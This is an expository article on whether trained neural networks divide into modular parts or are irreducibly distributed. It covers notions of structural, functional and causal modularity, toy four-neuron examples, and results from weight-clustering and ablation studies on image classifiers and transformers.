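# Whether trained neural networks are modular or irreducibly distributed

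## What it means for a network to be modular or distributed

A trained neural network is modular to the degree that it divides into parts that each do an identifiable job and depend little on one another to do it. In a fully distributed network, the elements share their work so thoroughly that no useful division exists. Programmers choose the divisions of ordinary software in advance, but the internal organisation of a typical neural network is a by-product of training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right. Whether that organisation has parts is therefore an empirical question. It matters because much of the research that tries to explain these networks studies one mechanism at a time.

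### The parts of a network

Hinton (1989) described networks of this kind as many simple, neuron-like processing elements, or "units", that each have an activity level and interact through weighted connections. A unit's activity level, or activation, is a single number. To compute it, the network multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into this one by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Training the network changes these weights.

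A network's neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, the last produces the output, and those between are called hidden layers. The activations of a hidden layer with D neurons are a list of D numbers, or a point in a D-dimensional activation space. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of that space. Most directions lie between the axes and correspond to combinations of neurons. A subspace is a set of directions, such as all those that lie in one plane of a three-dimensional space.

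Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which its layers update. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one, collects information from their streams in proportion to that relevance, and adds the result to the current token's stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately, using ordinary neurons that read the token's stream and add their output to it. The model converts the final state of the stream into probabilities for the next token. Since all heads and MLP layers read from and add to the same stream, a later component can in principle use the output of any earlier one.

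To find out what a component does, researchers most often ablate it. They replace its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and then let the rest of the network run as before. The change in the output measures what the component contributed.

### Three notions of modularity

A network is structurally modular if connections are strong within groups of neurons and weak between them. The general idea comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), an essay on what physical, biological and social systems have in common. Simon imagined a building with perfect outer insulation, good but imperfect walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, almost regardless of the neighbouring rooms, while the whole building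 takes days. A table of heat flows between cubicles would have large numbers in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and numbers smaller than some bound ε everywhere else. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Its subsystems behave almost independently over short periods. Over long periods, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the slow changes in the building.

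Simon also expected such systems in nature because complex things evolve much faster when they can pass through stable intermediate assemblies. This argument does not obviously apply to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and a half-trained network keeps its progress when training is interrupted.

Functional modularity means that different parts of the network serve different tasks or subtasks. Its best-known precursor is the theory of the mind in Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor gave nine marks of a mental module, including speed, automatic operation, a restricted subject matter and characteristic patterns of breakdown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), the central mark is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind while it processes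 its input. Visual illusions are the classic example, since two lines of equal length can still look unequal to a person who has measured them. Fodor held that perception and language have such modules but that reasoning and belief formation do not.

Few of Fodor's nine marks of modularity separate one part of a neural network from another. Every component runs automatically on every input, and a transformer's architecture encapsulates very little, because any component can read the whole residual stream. If a component ignores most of the stream, it does so because of its weights. Researchers on neural networks therefore use "functional module" in a looser sense than Fodor's. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) treats the term's proper definition as an open problem and warns against inferring function from structure. Earlier experiments by Béna and Goodman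 had shown that two groups of units do not always have separate functions, even when the connections between them are extremely sparse. Distinct functions also often benefit from sharing information. For example, knowing what an object is helps in locating it in a cluttered scene.

A system is causally modular if someone can disable or alter one part without changing what the others do. This notion comes from the philosophy of causation. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended a principle of causal inference by arguing that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulating their effects is already committed to it. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, applied the same thinking to mechanisms. He proposed that an intervention should in principle be able to change the behaviour of one component without necessarily interfering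 with that of the others. If every change to one component automatically changes the rules that govern another, the proposed division into components is wrong.

Not everyone accepts that causal systems must be modular in this sense. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argued against a version of the doctrine on which every effect has some cause that affects it alone. In a toaster, a lever moves the bread rack and also breaks the circuit. Because the rack is bolted to the lever, nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact, yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. Cartwright added that, by the same doctrine, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused.

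This objection does not apply to single neurons in a neural network, because an experimenter can overwrite any number in the computation without changing any other formula. Woodward's condition therefore holds trivially at that level. It becomes a real test only when someone proposes larger parts and describes each by its job, as in "these neurons handle grammar", because the description then has to stay true while the experimenter interferes with neighbouring parts.

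Neuropsychologists' standard version of this kind of test is the double dissociation, in which disabling part 1 harms task A and spares task B, while disabling part 2 does the reverse. The first result alone is weak evidence, because task A may just be harder and so suffer first from any damage. The second result rules out that explanation.

### Four neurons, two tasks

A very small network is enough to show the three notions coming apart. It receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either +1 or −1. Task A is to report *a*, and task B is to report *b*. Two hidden neurons, n₁ and n₂, read the inputs; n₃ copies n₁, and n₄ copies n₂. The weights are such that

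n₁ = *a* + *b*, n₂ = *a* − *b*, n₃ = n₁, n₄ = n₂,

answer A = (n₃ + n₄)/2, answer B = (n₃ − n₄)/2.

Substitution confirms that both answers are always right. The wiring among the four neurons forms two unconnected chains, n₁–n₃ and n₂–n₄, so structural modularity is perfect. Interventions give the following results.

| Intervention | Answer to task A | Answer to task B |
|---|---|---|
| Set n₁ and n₃ to zero | right if *a* and *b* differ, otherwise 0 | right if *a* and *b* differ, otherwise 0 |
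| Set n₂ and n₄ to zero | right if *a* and *b* agree, otherwise 0 | right if *a* and *b* agree, otherwise 0 |
| Subtract the average of n₃ and n₄ from both | always 0 | always right |
| Replace both n₃ and n₄ by their average | always right | always 0 |

Silencing either chain harms both tasks equally, so the chains are not functionally modular with respect to A and B. They are causally modular, because silencing one does not change what the other computes. One chain handles the cases in which the inputs agree, and the other handles those in which they differ. A researcher who had only the labels "task A" and "task B" would miss this division. The interventions in the last two rows of the table instead each remove a direction that runs across both neurons, and they produce a clean double dissociation between the tasks.

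Even with a formula, modularity depends on the choice of labels. In 2007, Hod Lipson proposed measuring how much a system's dependence on one element itself depends on other elements. Lange and colleagues express this as a second derivative, ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the error on the task and hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of two neurons in a layer. With squared error, the value for n₃ and n₄ is +½ on task A and −½ on task B, so each task alone makes the neurons interdependent by this measure. When the errors on both tasks are summed, the terms cancel and the neurons count as independent.

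Other weights on the same four neurons give a different disagreement. Let n₁ = *a* + 10, n₂ = *b*, n₃ = n₁ − 10 and n₄ = n₂ + 0.2n₁ − 2, and let the signs of n₃ and n₄ be the answers to tasks A and B. On ordinary inputs, n₃ equals *a*, and n₄ equals *b* + 0.2*a*, which always has the sign of *b*. Each chain now serves its own task, and only one weak link joins them. But if an experimenter sets n₁ to zero, n₄ becomes *b* − 2, which is always negative, so the network gets task B wrong whenever *b* is +1. The network is therefore functionally modular on ordinary inputs but not causally modular under this intervention. If the experimenter instead sets n₁ to its average value of 10, the network fails at task A but still performs task B correctly. The results differ because n₁ is never zero on ordinary inputs, and the rest of the network depends on that. A report that two parts are or are not causally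 independent is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the replacement value.

### What "distributed" can mean

The opposite view developed in the parallel distributed processing research of the 1980s, which modelled thought as the joint activity of many simple units. Hinton (1986), in a chapter with James McClelland and David Rumelhart, contrasted local representation, in which one unit stands for one concept, with distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each concept and each unit helps represent many concepts. Distributed representation is attractive partly because of its capacity. Ten on-or-off units can represent ten things if each thing has its own unit, but 1,024 if each pattern of activity represents a different thing.

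Superposition is a narrower idea. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space, where a feature is some property of the input that the network represents. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features. Each feature can have its own direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −½. A function that sets negative numbers to zero then removes those two readings. The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together. But it complicates interventions, because removing the first feature's direction from the layer also lowers the reading of the second, when that one is present, from 1 to ¾.

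People who call a network distributed may mean any of three claims. The weakest is that every neuron, or nearly every one, takes part in several tasks rather than specialising in one. A stronger claim is that no change of coordinates separates the tasks, so they remain mixed along directions other than the neuron axes too. The strongest claim, irreducibility, is that no division into parts, however coarse or fine, gives a usable account of what the network does.

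Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) express the difference between the first two claims mathematically in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiply a layer's activations **h** by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else the layer carries. If Q can only reorder the neurons, a successful split means that the two functions occupy different neurons. If Q can be any rotation, a successful split means that they occupy perpendicular subspaces. The loosest option allows any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number (the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches any direction), so the subspaces need not be perpendicular. Without the bound, Q could separate two almost parallel directions by magnifying a tiny difference between them. To test a split causally, the experimenter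 sets one block to zero, undoes the multiplication and looks for a double dissociation.

In the first of the two four-neuron networks, no reordering of n₃ and n₄ separates the tasks, but a 45-degree rotation separates them completely, so the mildest claim is true of that layer and the bolder one is false. Saha and colleagues report the same combination in trained networks, including some that earlier researchers had judged non-modular.

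Distributed coding does not by itself show that computations are inseparable. If a network uses separate neurons for two tasks, one can rotate a layer's activations so that every neuron carries some of both, and build the reverse rotation into the weights that read the layer. The outputs stay the same and the two computations remain as independent as before, but no neuron in that layer is specialised. The construction is exact wherever no function acts on the neurons one by one between the two rotations, as in a transformer's residual stream. Where such a function does act, the neuron axes matter to the computation, and rotating the activations can change the outputs. As Saha and colleagues point out, a distributed representation also need not contain any subspaces that selectively support different computations. Finding out whether it does requires intervening on the network.

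Irreducibility is much harder to establish than either of the other claims. It denies that any usable division exists, including divisions of the weights, nonlinear divisions, and coarse ones that treat whole layers as parts. A single good decomposition would refute it, but a failed search with one method rules out only some of the possible divisions. What counts as usable is also debatable. Simon observed that the number of systems that count as nearly decomposable depends on how small one requires ε to be, and two researchers who tolerate different amounts of leftover interaction can disagree about whether the same measurements show that a network has parts.

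### Measuring how much two tasks share

Many experiments find one set of components that matters for task A and another for task B, then measure how much the sets coincide. The usual measure is overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two sets of 100 neurons that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or one third rather than one half. Unequal sizes also limit the overlap, so a set of 10 neurons wholly inside a set of 100 scores only 0.1.

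An overlap figure needs a chance value beside it. Suppose a network has N components and each set is a random draw of a fraction *p* of them. A given component falls into both sets with probability *p*², so the sets share about *p*²N components. Together they cover about (2*p* − *p*²)N, since adding the two sizes counts the shared components twice. Dividing one by the other gives an expected overlap of about

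*p*²/(2*p* − *p*²) = *p*/(2 − *p*).

Two randomly drawn sets that each hold 10% of the components have an expected overlap, measured as intersection over union, of about 5.3%. For sets that each hold 0.1%, it is about 0.05%. An overlap of 5% is therefore close to chance for the larger sets but about a hundred times chance for the smaller ones.

Even when compared with the right baseline, overlap is evidence only about the weakest of the three claims. In the first four-neuron network, every neuron matters for both tasks, so the overlap is 1, the maximum, even though the tasks separate perfectly along other directions. Low overlap can also mislead. If a network has redundant copies of one mechanism, two tasks may rely on different copies and share no components, even though the network computes the same thing for both.

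## Clustering a network by its connection weights

Structural modularity is the easiest of the three notions to test because the test needs only the trained weights, not a list of tasks or any interventions. Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for it in a range of image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), and their method is still in use.

### From weights to clusters

The method first turns the network into a graph. In a multilayer perceptron, a network made only of ordinary layers of neurons, every neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and output scores. Edges join neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection weight between its two neurons. In a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel, the set of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions.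 The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the filter slice that links them.

The next step divides the nodes into *k* clusters (12 in the main experiments) and scores the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the cluster) / (total weight touching the cluster's neurons),

where the sum runs over the clusters. The denominator adds up the connections of each neuron in turn, so it counts an edge inside the cluster twice. A low score means well-separated clusters. Dividing the score by *k* gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that crosses its boundary.

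Suppose neurons p and q in one layer connect to r and s in the next, with weights of 9 on p–r and q–s and weights of 1 on p–s and q–r. Each neuron's connections add up to 10. The cluster {p, r} has a total weight of 20, of which 2 connects to neurons outside the cluster, a fraction of 0.1. The fraction for {q, s} is also 0.1, and the n-cut is the sum of the two, 0.2. If all four weights are 5, half of each cluster's total weight connects outside it and the n-cut is 1.0.

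A network with hundreds of neurons has too many possible divisions to check them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division approximately. It uses the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A, where A is the table of edge weights, D is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge weight and I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that is only scaled by a constant when multiplied by L. That constant is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give similar numbers to strongly connected neurons. In the first example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number. The next is 0.2, and its eigenvector gives +1 to p and r and −1 to q and s, so the signs show the right division. With all weights at 5, the second eigenvalue rises to 1.

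The algorithm uses the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues to give each neuron *k* coordinates, then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. The eigenvalues also indicate how well separated the clusters are. According to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), a layer with four distinct clusters should have a fourth eigenvalue near 0 and a fifth near 1.

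### What counts as a low score

Suppose a network is divided into *k* clusters without regard to its weights, and each cluster has the same total connection weight. Each cluster then holds 1/*k* of all the connection ends, so a fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* of its weight leads to other clusters. These fractions add up to a score of *k* − 1, which is 11 for 12 clusters. The untrained multilayer perceptrons of Filan and colleagues scored between 10.2 and 10.4, slightly below 11, because the algorithm can exploit chance differences among random weights and the fact that only adjacent layers connect.

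A fall in n-cut after training is weak evidence of organisation, because any unevenness in the weights makes a network easier to divide. If 90% of the weights are zero, some groups of neurons will be fairly well separated wherever the nonzero weights lie. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Each layer of a copy has the same weights as in the original, so a lower n-cut for the original must come from how training arranged them. The paper calls a low n-cut "absolute" clusterability and an n-cut below those of the shuffled copies "relative" clusterability. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 copies has a p-value just under 0.02.

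### Results on image classifiers

The small multilayer perceptrons had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues trained some of them with dropout, which turns off randomly chosen neurons during training. They measured each network before and after pruning, a further phase of training that removed 90% of the weights. The table also includes small CNNs and a larger VGG-type CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each row is an average over five networks.

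| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | plain | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
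| Small CNN, MNIST | pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The perceptrons passed the test every time, and the clothing data gave the same result, but the margins are modest. With dropout and pruning, about 70% of a cluster's connection weight leaves the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. Without either, the figures are 84% and 85%. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four clusters and 320 shuffles, and described trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that version, only one of ten perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout beat all its shuffled copies,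 and five scored worse than every copy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues likewise found the clusters in pre-trained models "highly enmeshed".

The results for the small CNNs were mostly negative. None of the 40 that Filan and colleagues pruned beat all its copies. Without pruning, only those trained with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (L2) passed reliably, with an n-cut of 8.05 against 10.25 on MNIST. The VGG networks passed reliably only with both dropout and pruning.

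An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, gave stranger results. Pruned perceptrons trained with it on MNIST scored 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. The copies' low scores probably come from a few tiny groups of neurons that the shuffle happened to cut off from the rest, since a cluster with almost no outside connections lowers the n-cut however small it is. Filan and colleagues found this problem in some L2-trained networks with scores near zero, and retrained them until the scores were clearly higher.

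Six larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, did better. Filan and colleagues compared each with 100 shuffled copies. Five beat every copy, and the sixth, Inception-V3, beat 99. But ResNet-50 scored 4.125 against an average of 4.185 for its copies, a difference of half a percentage point in the share of weight that crosses a cluster's boundary. This difference is statistically overwhelming only because the copies' scores hardly vary. ResNet-50's low absolute score also comes mostly from its architecture, which the shuffled copies share.

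In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah raised the related worry that a bigger network may simply offer more chances to find a good cut, which leaves it unclear what to compare it with. Another contributor called the results mixed because the strongest ones depended on pruning, which was not common practice.

The result also depends on the number of clusters. Pruned perceptrons gave similar results with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but with two clusters, none of the 40 networks beat its shuffled copies. This is probably because the lowest-scoring way to cut such a network in two is between two layers. That cut severs every connection between them, and shuffling those connections doesn't change their total weight, so the trained network and its copies score alike. Low-scoring clusters can therefore be little more than blocks of layers.

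### Where the clusters come from

To test whether the training algorithm produces clusters automatically, Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, these networks scored no lower than untrained ones, and after pruning they scored no lower than their shuffled copies (9.34 against 9.33 without dropout). Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and all ten scored lower than their shuffled copies (8.75 against 9.15). Clusters therefore seem to accompany learning, even when the networks only memorise arbitrary labels.

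Pruning might also make a network easier to cluster almost by definition, since it deletes connections. A reply on the newsletter's page pointed out that some very sparse graphs, called expanders, are still hard to divide. Filan and colleagues also ran a stricter shuffle that left the deleted connections deleted and rearranged only the surviving weights. These copies were easier to cluster than ordinary shuffled ones, so the pattern of deleted connections helped, but the representative trained networks still scored lower, meaning they were even easier to cluster.

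If clusters arise because parts of a network work independently, tasks that can be done in parallel should strengthen them. For the "halves" datasets, Filan and colleagues squeezed two images side by side into one. In one version, both images belonged to the same class, which was the label. In the other, the classes were independent and the label was their sum modulo 10, so a network could benefit from processing each half separately before combining the results. On MNIST, pruned networks scored 8.46 on the sum task, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies, and 8.92 against 9.04 on the same-class task. On the clothing images, the sum task again gave the larger gap from the shuffled copies, but its absolute score was worse than the same-class task's (8.64 against 8.45).

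CNNs need a different design because they apply the same filters everywhere in an image. The two images in the "stack" datasets therefore went into separate input channels. Four of the 20 networks trained on sums beat all their copies, but none of the 20 trained on matching pairs did. The direction of this difference fits the hypothesis, but most of the networks that should have divided their work failed the test.

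Results from a third experiment contradicted the prediction. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions handled each kind of image, networks trained on the mixture should have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either source alone, but their n-cuts fell in between. Without dropout, pruned networks scored 7.36 on lines, 8.88 on digits, and 7.96 or 8.26 on the mixtures, depending on whether the two sources shared classes. Filan and colleagues caution that the line images are artificial, so the result is weak evidence against the prediction.

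The clearest positive case was a regression task in which a perceptron received two numbers, *x* and *y*, and had to output 512 polynomials built from the same eight products of powers, such as *x*²*y*. An obvious way to divide the work is to compute each product once and reuse it. Pruned networks scored 8.01 and their copies scored 9.30, one of the larger gaps in the paper. Filan and colleagues did not check whether the clusters matched the products.

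### Training for clusters

Small eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian guarantee that the graph divides well, so adding these eigenvalues to the training loss can promote clusters. Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, which training can reduce because they are differentiable. For a symmetric form of the Laplacian, the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the matrix is u uᵀ, where u is the corresponding unit eigenvector.

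Training can lower the penalty by rescaling weights without changing the network's output. In a network whose neurons set negative sums to zero, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output the same but changes the edge weights, and therefore the n-cut. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescaled the weights after every training step so that each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias had a fixed overall size.

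The penalty was tested on small perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. After pruning, it lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies rose from four in ten to seven in ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Before pruning, the penalised networks had an n-cut of 8.93, higher than the 8.14 average for their shuffled copies, so the penalty had apparently made the sizes of the weights more uneven without arranging them into better-separated groups.

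A method that needed less computation worked better on perceptrons. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplied the initial weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and then trained as usual. After pruning, the MNIST networks scored 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their copies and 8.88 for ordinary pruned networks, at nearly the same accuracy. About 48% of a cluster's weight crossed its boundary, down from 74%. Networks can evidently learn the digit task with either arrangement, so the amount of clustering in an ordinary network depends on the starting weights as well as the task. With milder factors, the method had little effect on small CNNs after pruning, and none of ten VGG networks scored better than its copies.

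### What the weights leave out

The rescaling loophole also affects the measurement itself, because two networks can have different n-cuts even if they compute the same function and their corresponding neurons differ only by constant factors. The graph also ignores the sign of each weight. It contains no information about the inputs either, so a strong connection from a neuron that is almost never active counts as much as an equally strong one that carries most of the signal. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by building a graph that links two neurons according to how many prompts depend heavily on both.

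This method also assumes that neurons are the right nodes for the graph. In the first four-neuron network described earlier, the two chains of hidden neurons have an n-cut of 0, the lowest possible, although neither chain is specific to a task. The directions that do separate the tasks do not appear in a graph of neurons. A network with a high n-cut may therefore still have parts, and a low n-cut does not show what the parts do. Filan (2024) accepts the second point in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, writing that modularity must have some functional relevance to help anyone understand a network.

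### Transformers

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied nearly the same test to DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images by treating small patches as tokens. Zhang treated each of its 12 MLP layers as a separate graph, split it into 12 clusters, and compared it with 20 shuffled copies. On average, the real weights scored 0.27 below the copies, with a gap of 0.45 in the first layer and 0.12 in the last. As in the earlier image classifiers, the difference is far too consistent to be chance, but it is small. The share of a cluster's weight that crosses its boundary is only about two percentage points lower than in the copies.

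Pruning 70% of the weights widened the gap to 0.54, and pruning 90% widened it to 1.03 but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Part of the increase came from the pattern of deletions, since the gap at 90% was 0.48 when measured against copies that kept this pattern.

Zhang also checked whether models with more modular weights also had more separate computations. For each of 100 image classes, an optimisation procedure searched for a small set of components that reproduced the model's decisions about that class while every other component was fixed at its average. At equal fidelity, these sets contained 15.0% of the components in the original model and about 15.8% in the models pruned by 70% and 90%. The set of components shared by nearly all classes did not shrink either. In this model, the mechanisms behind decisions did not become simpler even though the modularity gap increased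 nearly fourfold.

Zhang's graphs cover one MLP layer at a time. They leave out attention and the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, included the stream by measuring how well the directions that one component writes to match the directions that a later component reads. If W is the matrix through which the first writes and R the matrix through which the second reads, their coupling is

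C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For randomly oriented components in a stream of *d* numbers, C² averages 1/*d*.

Across seven language models, between 70% and 89% of pairs of attention heads had couplings more than two standard deviations above or below this chance value. Because so many pairs differ from chance, that difference cannot pick out modules. Wang therefore applied a stricter standard to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, and kept only connections that were exceptional compared with other trained connections of the same kind spanning the same number of layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 connections.

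Wang then grouped the heads with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more internal connections than expected from each node's total connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) had found that on multilayer perceptrons the algorithm produces groups that span too few layers and don't reflect the direction of processing. In GPT-2, the algorithm produced five groups, each spanning at least eight of the model's 12 layers.

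One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what came after the earlier occurrence. Wang fixed the output of each of the 30 heads at its average and gave the model random sequences of tokens, each followed by an exact copy. Normally the model predicts the copy much better than the original. This ablation removed 94.7% of that advantage, while ablating random sets of heads, matched in number and layer, removed a median of 1.9%. Ablating the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%, so clustering by weights had also found other heads that contribute to copying.

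This is stronger evidence for a working part than any n-cut, because it includes an intervention. But Wang chose that community because its function was already known, and did not ablate the other four, so there is no double dissociation. The five communities also come from a graph that keeps under 4% of the possible connections between heads, and the weaker connections it omits may still carry information between communities.

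## Whether groups found in the wiring share a function

A cluster of strongly connected neurons is only a candidate module, because the weights alone do not show what the neurons do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with the clusterability study, used that study's spectral method to divide image classifiers into clusters and then examined how each cluster behaved.

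### Importance and coherence

They started from an ideal case, a network in which every subtask is necessary and has a single group of neurons that does nothing else. Removing such a group should damage the network's performance, a property they call importance. The group's neurons should also respond to related features of the input, a property they call coherence. A computer can test every group in a network for both properties, but neither proves that a group has a function people could identify.

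Layers at different depths tend to represent different things, so Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured importance as the drop in accuracy after cutting a group's connections. They measured coherence by optimising an image to excite the whole group as strongly as possible. A high total activation means one image can excite most of the neurons at once, which suggests they detect related things.

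Two numbers summarise each comparison. The Fisher statistic is

−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of groups and *p*ᵢ is the rank of group *i* among its random counterparts, scaled to lie between 0 (unusually important or coherent) and 1. If clusters were no better than random groups, it would average 0.98. The logarithm gives most weight to the lowest ranks, so a few outstanding groups can raise the statistic even if the rest are ordinary. The effect measure describes the typical group instead. It averages 2*x*/(*x* + μ), where *x* is a group's score and μ is the mean score of its random counterparts. A group that scores the same as random groups gets 1, one that scores twice as much gets 1.33, and one that scores half as much gets 0.67.

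The table gives the results for clusters that Hod and colleagues found from the weights of the whole network. Each of the first three rows combines results from five networks.

| Network and data | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect | Coherence: Fisher statistic | Coherence: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.00 |
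| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |

All five Fisher statistics for importance are significantly above chance, but three of the effects are below 1. In those networks, the clustering found some unusually important groups, but the typical group mattered less than a random one. The evidence for coherence is weaker. The paper's discussion claims coherence for every network, but the small CNNs showed none under any of four clustering methods. In the two ImageNet networks tested for coherence, the effect was reliable but small, with scores roughly 10% to 20% above those of random groups. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues on the same line of work, describes image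 classifiers as often "highly clusterable and locally specialized", which is a stronger claim than these effect sizes support.

Hod and colleagues also came close to testing for dissociations. If a cluster served particular classes of image, removing it should hurt performance on some classes much more than on others. They measured the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit class, and only the CIFAR-10 network had significantly more clusters with large gaps than chance would produce. Even there, the typical cluster had a smaller gap than a random group of neurons. In VGG-16 the Fisher statistics were between 0.49 and 0.70, so removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. This doesn't rule out modules, since a cluster that detects edges or textures would serve nearly every class. But the clusters do not correspond to the image classes, which were the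 only list of tasks available, and the experiments did not identify any other function for them.

The function of the clusters is fairly clear in one case, perceptrons trained to add two digits placed side by side. Hod and colleagues mapped which pixels each first-layer cluster responded to, and almost every cluster favoured one half of the image, unlike random groups of neurons. However, the graph already includes these neurons' connections to the pixels, so in this layer a neuron's wiring and its preferred inputs are nearly the same thing, and the result is not evidence about deeper layers.

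### Clusters of near-copies

A set of neurons that all do the same thing would be coherent, and perhaps important, without being a module in any interesting sense. Hod and colleagues doubted that such redundancy explains their results, partly because they also tried clustering neurons by how strongly their activations correlated. This method should find duplicates better than clustering by weights, but overall its groups were not reliably more important or coherent.

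The CIFAR-10 network is an exception. Its coherence statistics were 2.34 and 2.67 for the two activation-based clusterings, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for the two weight-based ones. It was also trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy.

Their other reason comes from training the same architecture without dropout or an L2 penalty. In most conditions, important groups were still more common among these networks' clusters than chance would predict, and the typical cluster was about as important as a random group rather than less important. The paper's coherence figures for these networks can't be used, because they repeat the figures from the ablation experiments, apparently through a copying error.

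Lange and colleagues found more direct evidence that dropout produces clusters of near-copies. They ignored the wiring and grouped the neurons of each hidden layer by how similarly they behaved, using the modularity score Q from network science. For a given division of the neurons into clusters,

Q = Σ (*e* − *a*²),

where the sum runs over the clusters. Here *e* is the share of all pairwise similarity that lies inside the cluster, and *a* is the cluster's share when each pair's similarity counts once for each of its two neurons. The term *a*² is the share one would expect inside the cluster if similarity were spread among neurons in proportion to their totals.

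For example, four neurons might form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 inside each pair and 0.1 between neurons from different pairs. The two similarities inside the pairs add up to 1.8 and the four between them add up to 0.4, so if each pair is a cluster, 82% of the total lies inside the clusters. Each cluster has *a* = ½, and Q is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. If all the similarities were equal, the same division would score −0.17, which is worse than the 0 that a single cluster of all four neurons always scores. Lange and colleagues used an approximate search for the division with the highest Q, without fixing the number of clusters in advance.

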